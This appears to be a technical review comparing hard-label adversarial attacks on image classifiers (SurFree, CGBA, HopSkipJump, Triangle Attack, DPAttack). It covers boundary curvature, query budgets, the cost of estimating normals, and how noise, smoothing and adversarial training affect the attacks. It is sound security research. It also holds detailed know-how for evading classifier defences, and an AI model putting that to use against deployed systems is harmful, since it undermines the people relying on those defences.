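Sun grouped the estimates by the distortion at which the attack made them. The published averages are logarithms with no stated base, but they must be natural logarithms, because in base 10 the highest would convert to values above the cut-off of 1,000. The table shows them converted back to relative curvatures for standard classifiers, with 50 image pairs for each data set.

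| Data set | Distortion | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 to 3 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 to 4 | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | 0 to 10 | 9.3 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 10 to 20 | 11 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet | 20 to 30 | 19 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 30 to 40 | 26 | 0.41 |

Targeted boundaries are more curved in every row, by a factor of 2 to 7 on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 62 on ImageNet. At a distortion of 30 to 40 on ImageNet, the typical targeted circle's radius is only 4 percent of the current distortion. The targeted figures also fall as the distortion shrinks, which supports Reza and colleagues' explanation for CGBA's improvement late in an attack.

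Oblique slices exaggerate curvature, but that can't explain the difference. The closest image in the target class is at least as far away as the closest image across all wrong classes. So at the same distortion, a targeted slice should, if anything, exaggerate curvature less than an untargeted one.

The absolute values are less reliable. In another test on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, also at distortions of 1 to 2 and with 30 initial probes, the average works out to 4.5 instead of 0.53. Sun doesn't explain the gap. It may arise because this test drew its probes from a reduced set of frequencies, while the main experiments used the full space, following CGBA's settings for CIFAR-10.

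In the same test, with 300 estimates for each number of probes, the average fell from 6.0 with 10 initial probes to 4.4 with 40. Sun concludes that a better estimate of the normal points towards a flatter part of the adversarial region. The drop could also come from the geometry of the slice, since a plane that lies closer to the true normal exaggerates the curvature less.

### Standard and robustly trained classifiers

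To compare standard and robust models, Sun ran targeted attacks on 100 image pairs per data set. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. The table gives relative curvatures for the nearest and farthest distortion ranges, which are 1 to 2 and 5 to 6 for CIFAR-10, and 30 to 40 and 70 to 80 for ImageNet. Of the robust CIFAR-10 models, the table shows only those trained against Euclidean perturbations.

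| Data set and model | Robust accuracy | Nearest range | Farthest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0% | 0.53 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 66% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 79% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 84% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet, standard | 0% | 26 | 31 |
| ImageNet, robust | 26% | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet, robust | 29% | 2.2 | 11 |
| ImageNet, robust | 35% | 1.2 | 8.2 |

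Every robust model has a flatter boundary than the standard one. Four more CIFAR-10 models, trained to resist small changes to every colour value, have relative curvatures of 0.05 to 0.19 in the nearest range. Curvature only roughly tracks how robust a model is, though Sun says it follows the exact degree of robustness. On ImageNet, the model with 29 percent robust accuracy has a more curved boundary than the one with 26 percent.

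Sun also tested other kinds of robust models on 50 image pairs each. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, reduced the relative curvature on ImageNet to between 1.2 and 2.5 in the nearest range. Models trained to cope with common corruptions such as blur had a relative curvature of 15 to 18, compared with 26 for standard models.

Part of the difference between standard and robust models probably comes from the slices. A robust model's closest adversarial image is farther away, so at the same distortion its slices contain more of the normal and exaggerate the curvature less. In Paiton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, half of the correctly classified images had an adversarial image within about 0.1 for the standard network and 0.8 for the adversarially trained one. If Sun's models differ by a similar factor, slices exaggerate the standard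 model's curvature about eight times as much as the robust model's, a factor as large as many of the gaps in the table.

Paiton and colleagues' own measurements avoid this problem because they use the network's derivatives at the boundary. They also show a flatter boundary after adversarial training, so Sun's finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary is well supported, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

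### CDBA: using the curvature in an attack

A second binary search in every iteration would use many queries, so CDBA first checks whether the search is likely to help. It pauses CGBA's arc search when the gap between the adversarial and non-adversarial ends is still 1,000 times the final tolerance. It then queries one image on the curvature path, at the same distance from *o* as the non-adversarial end. If this image is adversarial, the attack continues along the curvature path. Otherwise, it finishes the arc search.

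Sun also found that following the full curvature path can lead to a local minimum. CDBA therefore turns only part of the way from γ towards θ, to the angle γ − α(γ − θ). With α = 1, it follows the original path, and with α = 0, it searches the straight line from *b*′ to *o*. Sun equates the α = 0 case with CGBA-H, but CGBA-H starts its straight-line search from a different point on the arc.

The table gives mean distortions for targeted attacks on a standard ResNet-50, using 100 pairs of ImageNet images.

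| Attack | 250 queries | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 96.93 | 94.11 | 91.63 | 89.05 |
| CGBA-H | 82.78 | 74.13 | 68.60 | 63.91 |
| CDBA, α = 1 | 81.72 | 73.86 | 68.37 | 64.23 |
| CDBA, α = 0.75 | 82.25 | 73.85 | 67.69 | 62.78 |

At 1,000 queries, the better version of CDBA is 1.8 percent ahead of CGBA-H, and the version with α = 1 has fallen slightly behind. Sun doesn't report uncertainty or test larger budgets or other networks, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

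The circle seems to be a reasonable approximation. In a separate test on 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, the full curvature path with α = 1 reduced distortion more per iteration than CGBA-H or two other values of α, though that comparison doesn't count the extra queries. There may also be little to gain when the adversarial region is narrow, since CGBA-H can already end very close to the best point in the plane.

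### Smoother or more curved in targeted attacks?

Ma and colleagues also describe the target class's region as narrow, but they conclude that this makes the local boundary smoother. They inferred the smoothness from the small advantage of Tangent Attack's half-ball over its semi-ellipsoid in targeted attacks, and didn't measure curvature. That advantage wasn't consistent on CIFAR-10.

The two sides may also be describing the boundary at different scales. Tangent Attack takes short steps in a narrow region, and any smooth boundary looks flat over a short enough distance. Reza and colleagues' slices show the boundary over a wide range of directions from *o*, and Sun compares the curvature with the whole distance from *o* to *b*. A targeted boundary could therefore be flat enough for one of Tangent Attack's steps but too curved for CGBA's arc. At the scale of searches around *o*, the direct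 measurements support Reza and colleagues.

The findings also conflict on which data set has flatter boundaries. Ma and colleagues needed a narrower ellipsoid on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet and speculate that ImageNet boundaries are flatter. However, Sun's estimates of relative curvature are generally higher on ImageNet, especially in targeted attacks. These estimates are more direct evidence of curvature than the ellipsoid width that works best in an attack.

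### Does adversarial training flatten the boundary?

Reza and colleagues suggest that their attacks do well against an adversarially trained model because such training flattens the boundary. They cite Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose main result is about the loss. Ma and colleagues write instead that two forms of adversarial training significantly increase the boundary's curvature. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which further training makes a network less robust on new images. They cite *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) and note that the semi-ellipsoid outperformed the half-ball against both kinds of model.

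That attack result is weak evidence of higher curvature, because the semi-ellipsoid also did better against two defences that compress or filter the image without adversarial training, and usually did better in untargeted attacks on undefended ImageNet models.

The two claims may also involve different comparisons. Sun, like Paiton and colleagues, compares adversarially trained networks with standard ones. Robust overfitting concerns what happens as adversarial training continues, so the boundary could become more curved late in training and still be flatter than a standard network's. In Sun's sample, a model by Zhang and colleagues has a relative curvature of 0.18 at distortions of 1 to 2, compared with 0.53 for the standard model. This supports the claim that robust models are flatter, but researchers would have to measure the same network at several stages of training to test whether its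 curvature rose.

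## Query counts compared with gradient-estimating attacks

An attacker with a fixed query budget wants the attack that produces the least distortion within that budget. Papers on SurFree and its successors report results in different units and use images of different sizes and search spaces of different dimensions, so some of the apparent differences between attacks come from these choices.

### Putting the measures on one scale

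Most papers report the median distortion, the mean distortion or the success rate. Half of the attacked images end at or below the median, however badly the attack does on the rest, while a few very large distortions on the hardest images raise the mean. The success rate is the share of images that an attack brings within a distortion limit using a given number of queries.

The choice between median and mean can change which attack looks better. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer with 10,000 queries, Reza and colleagues report medians of 2.53 for SurFree and 3.86 for HopSkipJump. For the same budget and type of network, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* reports means of 6.30 and 5.64, reversing the order. The two tests also used different images and settings, so the measure may not be the only cause. But one would expect this reversal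 if SurFree does well on most images and gets stuck on a minority.

Euclidean distortion equals the root-mean-square error (RMSE) times the square root of the number of colour values in the image. This square root is 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image, 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, and 518 for a 299 by 299 pixel one.

| RMSE | Typical change on the 0–255 scale | Distortion, 32 × 32 | Distortion, 224 × 224 | Distortion, 299 × 299 |
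|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.55 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.0316 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 16.4 |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 19.4 | 25.9 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 5.5 | 38.8 | 51.8 |

The second row is the success limit in the *Boosting* paper and in the later work of Xu and colleagues. Both define it as √(0.001 × the number of colour values), an RMSE of 0.0316 at any image size. Reza and colleagues use a much stricter limit for untargeted attacks, a distortion of 2.5, or an RMSE of 0.0064. Wang and colleagues use RMSE limits of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 for Triangle Attack. Because the limits differ, success rates from these papers can't be ranked together.

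Some attacks limit the largest change to any colour value instead. If no value changes by more than 0.05, the RMSE can't exceed 0.05 either, so every success under this limit also counts under an RMSE limit of 0.05. The reverse isn't true, because an attack can keep the RMSE low while changing a few values a lot.

### Six attacks on ResNet-50

The CGBA paper has the broadest published comparison of the geometric attacks. Reza and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. The table gives median distortions for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

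| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 6.46 | 3.76 | 2.49 | 1.79 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 4.72 | 3.54 | 2.71 | 2.20 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 6.36 | 3.77 | 2.46 | 1.70 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.58 | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 4.42 | 2.65 | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 2.55 | 1.44 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

CGBA has the lowest median in every column. After 2,500 queries, its median is 2.55, compared with 4.42 for SurFree. By interpolation, SurFree needs about 5,400 queries to reach 2.55, and HopSkipJump needs about 9,700.

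At 1,000 queries, Triangle Attack is well ahead of SurFree and almost level with CGBA. Its median then stalls near 5, falling by only 1.5 over the next 19,000 queries. This hardly affects an attacker who stops at 1,000 queries, but by 5,000 all the other attacks have passed Triangle Attack.

SurFree beats HopSkipJump throughout, with a median perturbation 37 percent smaller at 1,000 queries and 46 percent smaller at 20,000. GeoDA matches SurFree at 1,000 queries but then improves more slowly.

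Reza and colleagues repeated the test on VGG-16, ResNet-101 and a vision transformer. SurFree again beat HopSkipJump at every budget, and CGBA beat SurFree. Triangle Attack's results at 1,000 queries were less consistent. Its median on VGG-16 was 7.42, worse than SurFree's 6.01, but its median on the vision transformer was 8.86, better than both SurFree's 14.96 and CGBA's 10.62. Only CGBA-H, the variant of CGBA for narrow adversarial regions, did better there, at 8.35.

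The paper also gives the area under each curve of median distortion against queries. CGBA's area is 30 to 34 percent smaller than SurFree's on the four networks. The area given for GeoDA on ResNet-50, 129,362, is probably wrong. It is larger than HopSkipJump's 86,531, although GeoDA has the lower or equal median up to 7,500 queries. The published medians account for only about 60,000 of GeoDA's area. To make up the rest, its median would need to average about 70 over the first 1,000 queries, whereas the same calculation for VGG-16 gives about 12.

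### Unequal search spaces

The six attacks searched spaces of different dimensions. HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack drew their probes from all 150,528 dimensions. SurFree used 37,632 frequency coefficients, CGBA 9,408 and GeoDA about 5,600. Triangle Attack's standard version also varies only low frequencies. HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack therefore had the hardest task. The test didn't include QEBA, which runs HopSkipJump's cycle in a smaller space.

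The size of the search space strongly affected how SurFree and CGBA compared in a 100-image experiment by Reza and colleagues. In the largest space, with 84,672 coefficients, SurFree was ahead at 1,000 queries, with a distortion of 8.93 compared with 10.49 for CGBA, but CGBA led from 2,500 queries onwards. With 9,408 coefficients, CGBA was far ahead from the start, with a distortion of 5.29 compared with 9.88 for SurFree.

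CGBA thus needs its smaller space to lead at 1,000 queries, but not to lead in longer attacks. SurFree's results with 37,632 coefficients in this experiment call for caution. They match the main benchmark to the second decimal at all four budgets, so they probably come from the run on 1,000 images rather than the 100-image sample.

SurFree gained little from smaller spaces, perhaps because it already scales its changes to the original image's coefficients. High-frequency coefficients are usually small in photographs, so removing them makes little difference. CGBA's random probes have no such scaling and gain much more from a smaller space.

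On CIFAR-10, Reza and colleagues ran every attack in the full 3,072-dimensional space, which removes this source of unfairness. The table gives median distortions for untargeted attacks on an 18-layer network and a wide 40-layer one.

| Attack | 18-layer, 1,000 queries | 18-layer, 2,500 | 18-layer, 10,000 | 40-layer, 1,000 | 40-layer, 2,500 | 40-layer, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.531 | 0.279 | 0.161 | 0.739 | 0.336 | 0.148 |
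| GeoDA | 2.41 | 1.87 | 1.30 | 3.24 | 2.24 | 1.39 |
| Tangent Attack | 0.502 | 0.274 | 0.166 | 0.714 | 0.334 | 0.149 |
| Triangle Attack | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.433 | 0.949 | 0.697 | 0.541 |
| SurFree | 0.428 | 0.270 | 0.163 | 0.493 | 0.262 | 0.142 |
| CGBA | 0.409 | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.498 | 0.245 | 0.131 |

At 1,000 queries, SurFree and CGBA are nearly level, with SurFree very slightly ahead on the 40-layer network. SurFree leads HopSkipJump by 19 percent on one network and 33 percent on the other. By 10,000 queries, that lead is gone on the 18-layer network and down to 4 percent on the 40-layer network.

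Triangle Attack loses its early advantage over SurFree in this setting. This supports the earlier suspicion that much of its success on ImageNet comes from its low-frequency directions. GeoDA does worst by far, probably because errors in the estimated normal affect its search more directly than they affect the other attacks.

These results support Reza and colleagues' argument for estimating the normal when the budget is at least 2,500 queries, or when it is smaller and the probes come from a suitable low-frequency space. In the full space, 1,000 queries are not enough to distinguish the two approaches.

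### When an estimate is worth its queries

An idealised calculation shows why probing should be worth the queries it uses. It assumes that the boundary is flat, every search is exact and the whole normal *n* lies within the *m* dimensions from which the attacker draws directions. Under these assumptions, the additive law derived for SurFree applies, and each direction increases 1/*d*² in proportion to its squared component along *n*. The attacker has *k* queries.

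If the attacker searches random directions at *c* queries each, the budget covers *k*/*c* of them. The average squared component of a random direction is 1/*m*, so the total is

*k*/(*c* *m*).

Alternatively, the attacker can use all *k* queries to probe perpendicular directions *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ of length 1. Adding these directions, with signs set by the labels as in HopSkipJump, gives an estimate of the normal *n*. The estimate has length √*k* and its component along *n* is Σ|*n*·*r*ᵢ|, so the cosine between the estimate and the true normal is Σ|*n*·*r*ᵢ|/√*k*.

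Squaring the sum gives *k* squared terms, which average 1/*m*, and *k*(*k* − 1) products of two different terms, which average 2/(π*m*). Dividing by *k* gives the expected squared cosine:

[1 + 2(*k* − 1)/π]/*m* ≈ 2*k*/(π*m*).

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* proves the exact expression for Sign-OPT, a related attack that also learns only the sign of each component. The case of two perpendicular probes in a plane is small enough to check by hand. The squared cosine is then (1 + |sin 2θ|)/2, where θ is the angle between the normal and the first probe. Its average over all angles is 0.82, which matches the expression. For 100 probes, the approximation on the right is within 1 percent of the exact value.

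The two uses of the budget are equally good when 2*k*/(π*m*) = *k*/(*c* *m*), or

*c* = π/2 ≈ 1.57.

Probing is better if each random direction takes more than about 1.6 queries. Both gradient-free attacks exceed this, since Triangle Attack uses at least two and SurFree uses six to eight. In this model, the dimension *m* cancels out, so a smaller space helps both strategies equally.

An attacker who estimates the normal must also search the resulting plane. If that search takes *s* queries, the break-even point rises to 1.57(1 + *s*/*k*) queries per direction, where *k* is the number of probes in the batch. This is 2.0 for HopSkipJump, with a first batch of 100 probes and about 27 further queries, and 2.6 for CGBA, whose first batch is smaller. SurFree uses well over either number of queries per direction.

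The next table gives calculated rather than measured values for the three attacks under the same assumptions, with all of them drawing from the full 150,528 dimensions. Distortions are multiples of the minimum and start at 20. Query counts start at the first boundary point. The calculation assumes seven queries per direction for SurFree, which ignores its early run of failures, and uses HopSkipJump's real step lengths.

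| Queries | SurFree | HopSkipJump | CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| 500 | 18.3 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| 1,000 | 17.0 | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| 2,000 | 15.1 | 10.6 | 10.4 |

HopSkipJump's plateaus can also skew a comparison. In this model, its distortion stays at 14.8 from query 723 to query 972 and then drops to 13.5. Measuring distortion at 950 queries would therefore give a figure 10 percent higher than measuring it at 1,000.

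### Why SurFree beat the older attacks

Like the measured results, the calculation puts CGBA ahead of SurFree in longer attacks. But it predicts that HopSkipJump overtakes SurFree after about 300 queries, and in the measured results SurFree stays ahead of HopSkipJump for much longer.

Timing partly explains the difference in query counts. HopSkipJump's first jump overshoots in the full image space, so its first real improvement comes after the second batch, at about 295 queries. SurFree can improve as soon as its search in one plane succeeds.

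The search space explains more of SurFree's lead on ImageNet. If SurFree's 37,632 coefficients contained the whole normal, SurFree would be at 12.6 times the minimum after 1,000 queries under the model, ahead of HopSkipJump at 13.5. In practice, a space of that size would contain only part of the normal, but SurFree also adapts its directions to each image, which the model does not include. SurFree's lead was also much shorter when Maho and colleagues tested it with a whole-image transform.

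Neither explanation covers the CIFAR-10 results, where all the attacks searched the full space. For attacks that start at 20 times the minimum in 3,072 dimensions, the model predicts that HopSkipJump will reach 2.5 times the minimum after 1,000 queries and SurFree 4.5 times, but SurFree was ahead in the experiment.

The flat-boundary assumption probably overstates how useful an estimated normal is. HopSkipJump's tiny probes describe the boundary only at *b*, but the attack uses them for a jump that may be as long as the current distortion. SurFree instead queries images at the distance it intends to move. If the boundary curves over that distance, HopSkipJump's estimate becomes less useful, but a successful SurFree query still yields a closer adversarial image. The tests described here don't isolate this effect.

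CGBA's results are consistent with this explanation. Under the model, CGBA and HopSkipJump should have almost the same distortion, but CGBA's was 23 to 33 percent lower on CIFAR-10 at 1,000 queries. CGBA completes about eleven estimates within that budget and HopSkipJump only five, so CGBA's information about the boundary is more recent. Its arc search also can't end farther from the original image than it began. SurFree's early lead over HopSkipJump is therefore due much more to how HopSkipJump used its probes than to any general disadvantage of probing.

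### Comparisons by other groups

In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and colleagues (2021) survey 20 black-box attacks, including HopSkipJump, GeoDA, QEBA and SurFree. They say SurFree can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. They also complain that new attack papers often don't compare their method with the current best ones, and they propose a framework for deciding when two published success rates are comparable. The survey's results section compiles figures from the original papers, so it is useful for checking whether two experiments match but isn't independent evidence that SurFree beats the others.

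In newer tests, Xu and colleagues, from the group behind *Boosting*, attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on two models, Inception-v4 and Swin. Inception-v4 is a convolutional network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, and Swin is a transformer that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives mean distortions for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Reduced space | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
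|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | no | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| Tangent Attack | no | 42.2 | 11.7 | 46.7 | 10.5 |
| GeoDA | unclear | 20.1 | 9.7 | 36.9 | 19.1 |
| SurFree | unclear | 38.5 | 13.8 | 34.3 | 13.1 |
| QEBA | yes | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| CGBA-H | yes | 15.1 | 4.1 | 29.2 | 7.8 |
| ARS-OPT | no | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| ARS-OPT-S | yes | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |

SurFree is ahead of HopSkipJump at 2,000 queries on both networks but behind it at 6,000. This is consistent with Maho and colleagues' claim that SurFree is strongest at small query budgets, but not with the CGBA benchmark, where SurFree stayed ahead to the end. The difference between means and medians may again partly explain the disagreement.

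The table also shows how much the search space matters. QEBA uses the same cycle as HopSkipJump, but its mean distortion on Inception-v4 is about a third as large. CGBA-H and QEBA search in different ways, but their results are within about 12 percent of each other in all four columns. CGBA-H is slightly better at 2,000 queries and QEBA at 10,000. Tangent Attack gains almost nothing over HopSkipJump.

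Xu and colleagues mark GeoDA and SurFree as running without a reduced space. But their figures for both attacks repeat those in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, and that paper's settings list a low-frequency space for each, so the mark is probably wrong. If so, SurFree was searching a low-frequency space when Triangle Attack outperformed it in that test. On Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries, GeoDA did better than both.

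The two papers count as one test of the older attacks because of the repeated figures. Chen Ma, who led the work on Tangent Attack, is an author of both papers, but the test is independent of the teams that developed SurFree, Triangle Attack and CGBA.

Xu and colleagues introduced ARS-OPT, which, like Sign-OPT, looks for the direction from *o* in which the boundary is closest. It estimates the gradient of the distance to the boundary at a direction extrapolated from its recent progress, rather than at the current direction. This adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient method to an attacker who sees only labels. ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions.

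With 10,000 queries on Swin, ARS-OPT-S reaches about half the mean distortion of the geometric attack CGBA-H. On Inception-v4, CGBA-H is well ahead at 2,000 queries and slightly ahead at 8,000, and ARS-OPT-S leads by only 4 percent at 10,000.

In long targeted attacks, CGBA-H has lost its lead. The next table gives mean distortions from the same test.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 20,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 20,000 |
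|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 79.0 | 19.5 | 51.0 | 12.8 |
| Tangent Attack | 62.0 | 17.3 | 40.7 | 12.9 |
| SurFree | 74.9 | 23.2 | 61.3 | 18.7 |
| QEBA | 58.3 | 9.3 | 43.0 | 8.9 |
| CGBA-H | 56.3 | 11.6 | 37.8 | 10.8 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 59.2 | 7.4 | 34.8 | 3.8 |

The table includes SurFree, which Reza and colleagues had left out of their targeted tests because they classed it as untargeted. Its search relies only on whether an image is adversarial, so it also works when the attacker chooses the label, but not very well. On Swin it did worse than HopSkipJump at every query budget. Random directions probably succeed less often when the target region is narrow, since many of them leave the region almost at once.

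Attackers can do even better if they know the weights of other image classifiers. Xu and colleagues' PARS-OPT computes gradients on these substitute models and combines them with its random directions. With two substitutes, it reached a mean distortion of 9.9 on Inception-v4 and 12.7 on Swin after 2,000 untargeted queries, lower than any attack in the untargeted table.

However, the substitutes have to resemble the classifier under attack. With only ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as a substitute for Swin, the figure was 29.3, about the same as for CGBA-H without any substitute. Work on the substitutes doesn't count towards the query total, so a comparison by queries alone favours PARS-OPT over attacks that use only the labels.

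### A hundred queries or fewer

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested budgets as small as five queries. Their DPAttack limits the largest change to any colour value, so it only has to choose whether each value goes up or down. It groups neighbouring values whose changes start with the same sign, then reverses the sign of whole groups to test whether the boundary comes closer. Like SurFree and Triangle Attack, it uses no queries to estimate a normal to the boundary.

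The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images and ResNet-50, with no colour value changing by more than 0.05. ADBA is an earlier attack that also reverses groups of signs. TtBA combines the current direction with an estimated normal.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| TtBA | 0.0% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
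| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

With 100 queries, HopSkipJump can't finish its first batch of probes, so its successes at that budget come from the starting image and the first binary search. The sign-reversing attacks succeed on half to two thirds of the images with the same budget. These results don't transfer directly to Euclidean distortion, where changing every colour value by the same amount is rarely best. Liu and colleagues also compared DPAttack with SurFree, Tangent Attack, CGBA and CGBA-H under a Euclidean limit, and report that DPAttack had higher success rates and used fewer queries.

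HopSkipJump's success rate was 20.0 percent with 300 queries and 16.5 percent with 400. Extra queries can't undo a success, so the drop must come from random variation between runs. A lead of three or four points on 200 images is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

The average number of queries can be even more misleading, because Liu and colleagues, like many others, calculate it only for successful attacks. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest images will therefore look very efficient. With a limit of 1,000 queries, one version of an attack called Bounce had a median of 8 queries and DPAttack a median of 36, but Bounce succeeded on 22 percent of the images and DPAttack on 97.5 percent.

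DPAttack's starting direction may be its most useful part for the geometric attacks. DPAttack finds it without queries by dividing the original image into blocks, measuring how much each frequency varies from block to block, adding random changes in proportion to that variation, and keeping their signs. On ResNet-50, the average Euclidean distance to the boundary was 28.9 in these directions, compared with 49.4 in Gaussian noise directions and 55.2 toward a random image from another class.

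SurFree and CGBA can start from any adversarial image, so they could use the same directions. In the flat-boundary model, if CGBA started at 20 times the minimum and drew its probes from the full image space, it would need about 1,500 queries to achieve the same 41 percent reduction. It would need about 440 if it drew them from 9,408 low-frequency coefficients that hold half the normal's length. For an attacker with only a few hundred queries, a better starting direction could therefore matter more than the choice between SurFree and CGBA.

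## Defended and noisy classifiers

The searches described so far assume that a classifier always gives the same image the same label and reacts to very small changes. A defender can undermine both assumptions by adding random noise or compressing each image before classifying it. Adversarial training instead moves the boundary farther from the original images. A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and check incoming queries for signs of an attack.

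### One wrong label in a binary search

In the running example, images on the semicircular path are adversarial up to 53.1 degrees. A binary search between 0 and 90 degrees starts at 45 degrees, where the image is adversarial. If this one query wrongly comes back as non-adversarial, the attacker discards the upper half of the range, which contains the boundary. All later queries are at smaller angles and correctly come back as adversarial, so the search converges to 45 degrees, at a distance of 7.07 instead of 6.

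The opposite error is worse because it leaves the attacker with an image that isn't adversarial. If the classifier wrongly labels the image at 67.5 degrees as adversarial, the search converges to that angle, with an apparent distortion of 3.83.

A wrong label at the tenth halving moves the result by less than 0.1 degrees, which hardly affects the distortion but can ruin the next step of an attack that estimates gradients. In the example, the supposed boundary point could be 0.012 units from the boundary, about 60 times as far as a typical CGBA probe moves towards or away from it, so the probes would be useless. SurFree and Triangle Attack avoid this problem because they don't use such probes.

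If each label has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, a 19-query search like CGBA's has a 38 percent chance of avoiding errors. Querying each image three times and taking the majority label raises this to 87 percent, but the search then takes 57 queries. Repetition doesn't help if the classifier derives its noise from the image, because a mislabeled image then gets the same wrong label every time.

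Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured how label noise affects HopSkipJump on MNIST. When they randomly changed 5 percent of the labels the classifier returned, the attack's median perturbation became nearly four times as large, and at 10 percent it became six times as large. Repeating each query three times brought the perturbation almost back to its normal size at 5 percent noise, but at 10 percent it was still about twice that size. Their own attack, PopSkipJump, estimates the local noise level and adjusts its number of queries to match. It kept the perturbation at its normal size at both noise levels, with less than half the queries that threefold repetition needed.

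### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing takes its vote over copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If a share π of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, that label can't change within a Euclidean distance of

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(π),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.05 and π = 0.99, this certified radius is 0.12. A real classifier can only vote over a finite sample, so its labels near the boundary are random.

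Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, who developed SurFree, later tested this defence in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022). They attacked a ResNet-50 using 200 ImageNet images and up to 2,000 queries per image. The attacks were SurFree, HopSkipJump and RayS, an attack that searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest. The average distortions were at least 30 times the certified radius, so the certified radius greatly underestimates the distortion these attacks need.

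Voting over fewer copies made the classifier more robust against all three attacks, although a strong certificate requires many copies. In the flat-boundary model, the reason is that fewer votes make labels unreliable over a wider zone around the boundary. With a single copy and σ = 0.05, an image 0.05 units beyond the boundary gets the wrong label 16 percent of the time. With 101 copies, an image has to be within about 0.006 units of the boundary to be mislabelled as often.

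Adding more noise reduced accuracy by 3 percent at σ = 0.05 and 12 percent at σ = 0.15, with little extra robustness. Retraining the network on noisy images didn't solve the problem, and against RayS the retrained network was less robust than the undefended one.

Smoothing weakened RayS the least because RayS uses binary search only to refine its result. HopSkipJump sometimes crashed because all its probes received the same label. Maho and colleagues attribute this to the binary search rather than the probes. When the probe noise was larger than the smoothing noise, the normals estimated at the smoothed boundary were similar with and without smoothing.

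Smoothing can also move the boundary where it is curved. A flat boundary stays where it is, because noise is equally likely to push an image on it to either side. In an example that Maho and colleagues plotted, the smoothed boundary was about 4 units beyond the original one along the direction found by a white-box attack. An attacker must also decide how often an image has to fool a randomized classifier. Requiring success 80 percent of the time increased the distortion only slightly.

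Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that randomized defences add almost no robustness. PopSkipJump did as well against several of these defences as HopSkipJump did against the same models undefended. This result is easier to reconcile with that of Maho and colleagues if noise mainly slows the search. Maho and colleagues used attacks designed for fixed labels and stopped at 2,000 queries, while PopSkipJump uses more queries where labels are noisy. Testing a randomized classifier only with attacks designed for fixed labels can therefore make it look more robust than it is.

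### Larger final distortion or a slower search?

A large distortion after a fixed number of queries can mean that the closest adversarial image is far away, or that the attack hasn't found it yet. Results at several query budgets help distinguish these cases. The table gives the mean distortion Ma and colleagues report for untargeted Tangent Attack on CIFAR-10, where distortion is the largest change to any colour value.

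| Classifier | 300 queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| undefended, wide 28-layer network | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| adversarial training | 0.184 | 0.147 | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| TRADES | 0.195 | 0.163 | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.202 | 0.137 | 0.062 | 0.042 |
| JPEG compression | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| feature distillation | 0.089 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.060 |

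TRADES and Feature Scatter are variants of adversarial training, and feature distillation is a form of JPEG compression adapted to neural networks. All the defended classifiers are ResNet-50s, so small differences from the undefended network mean little.

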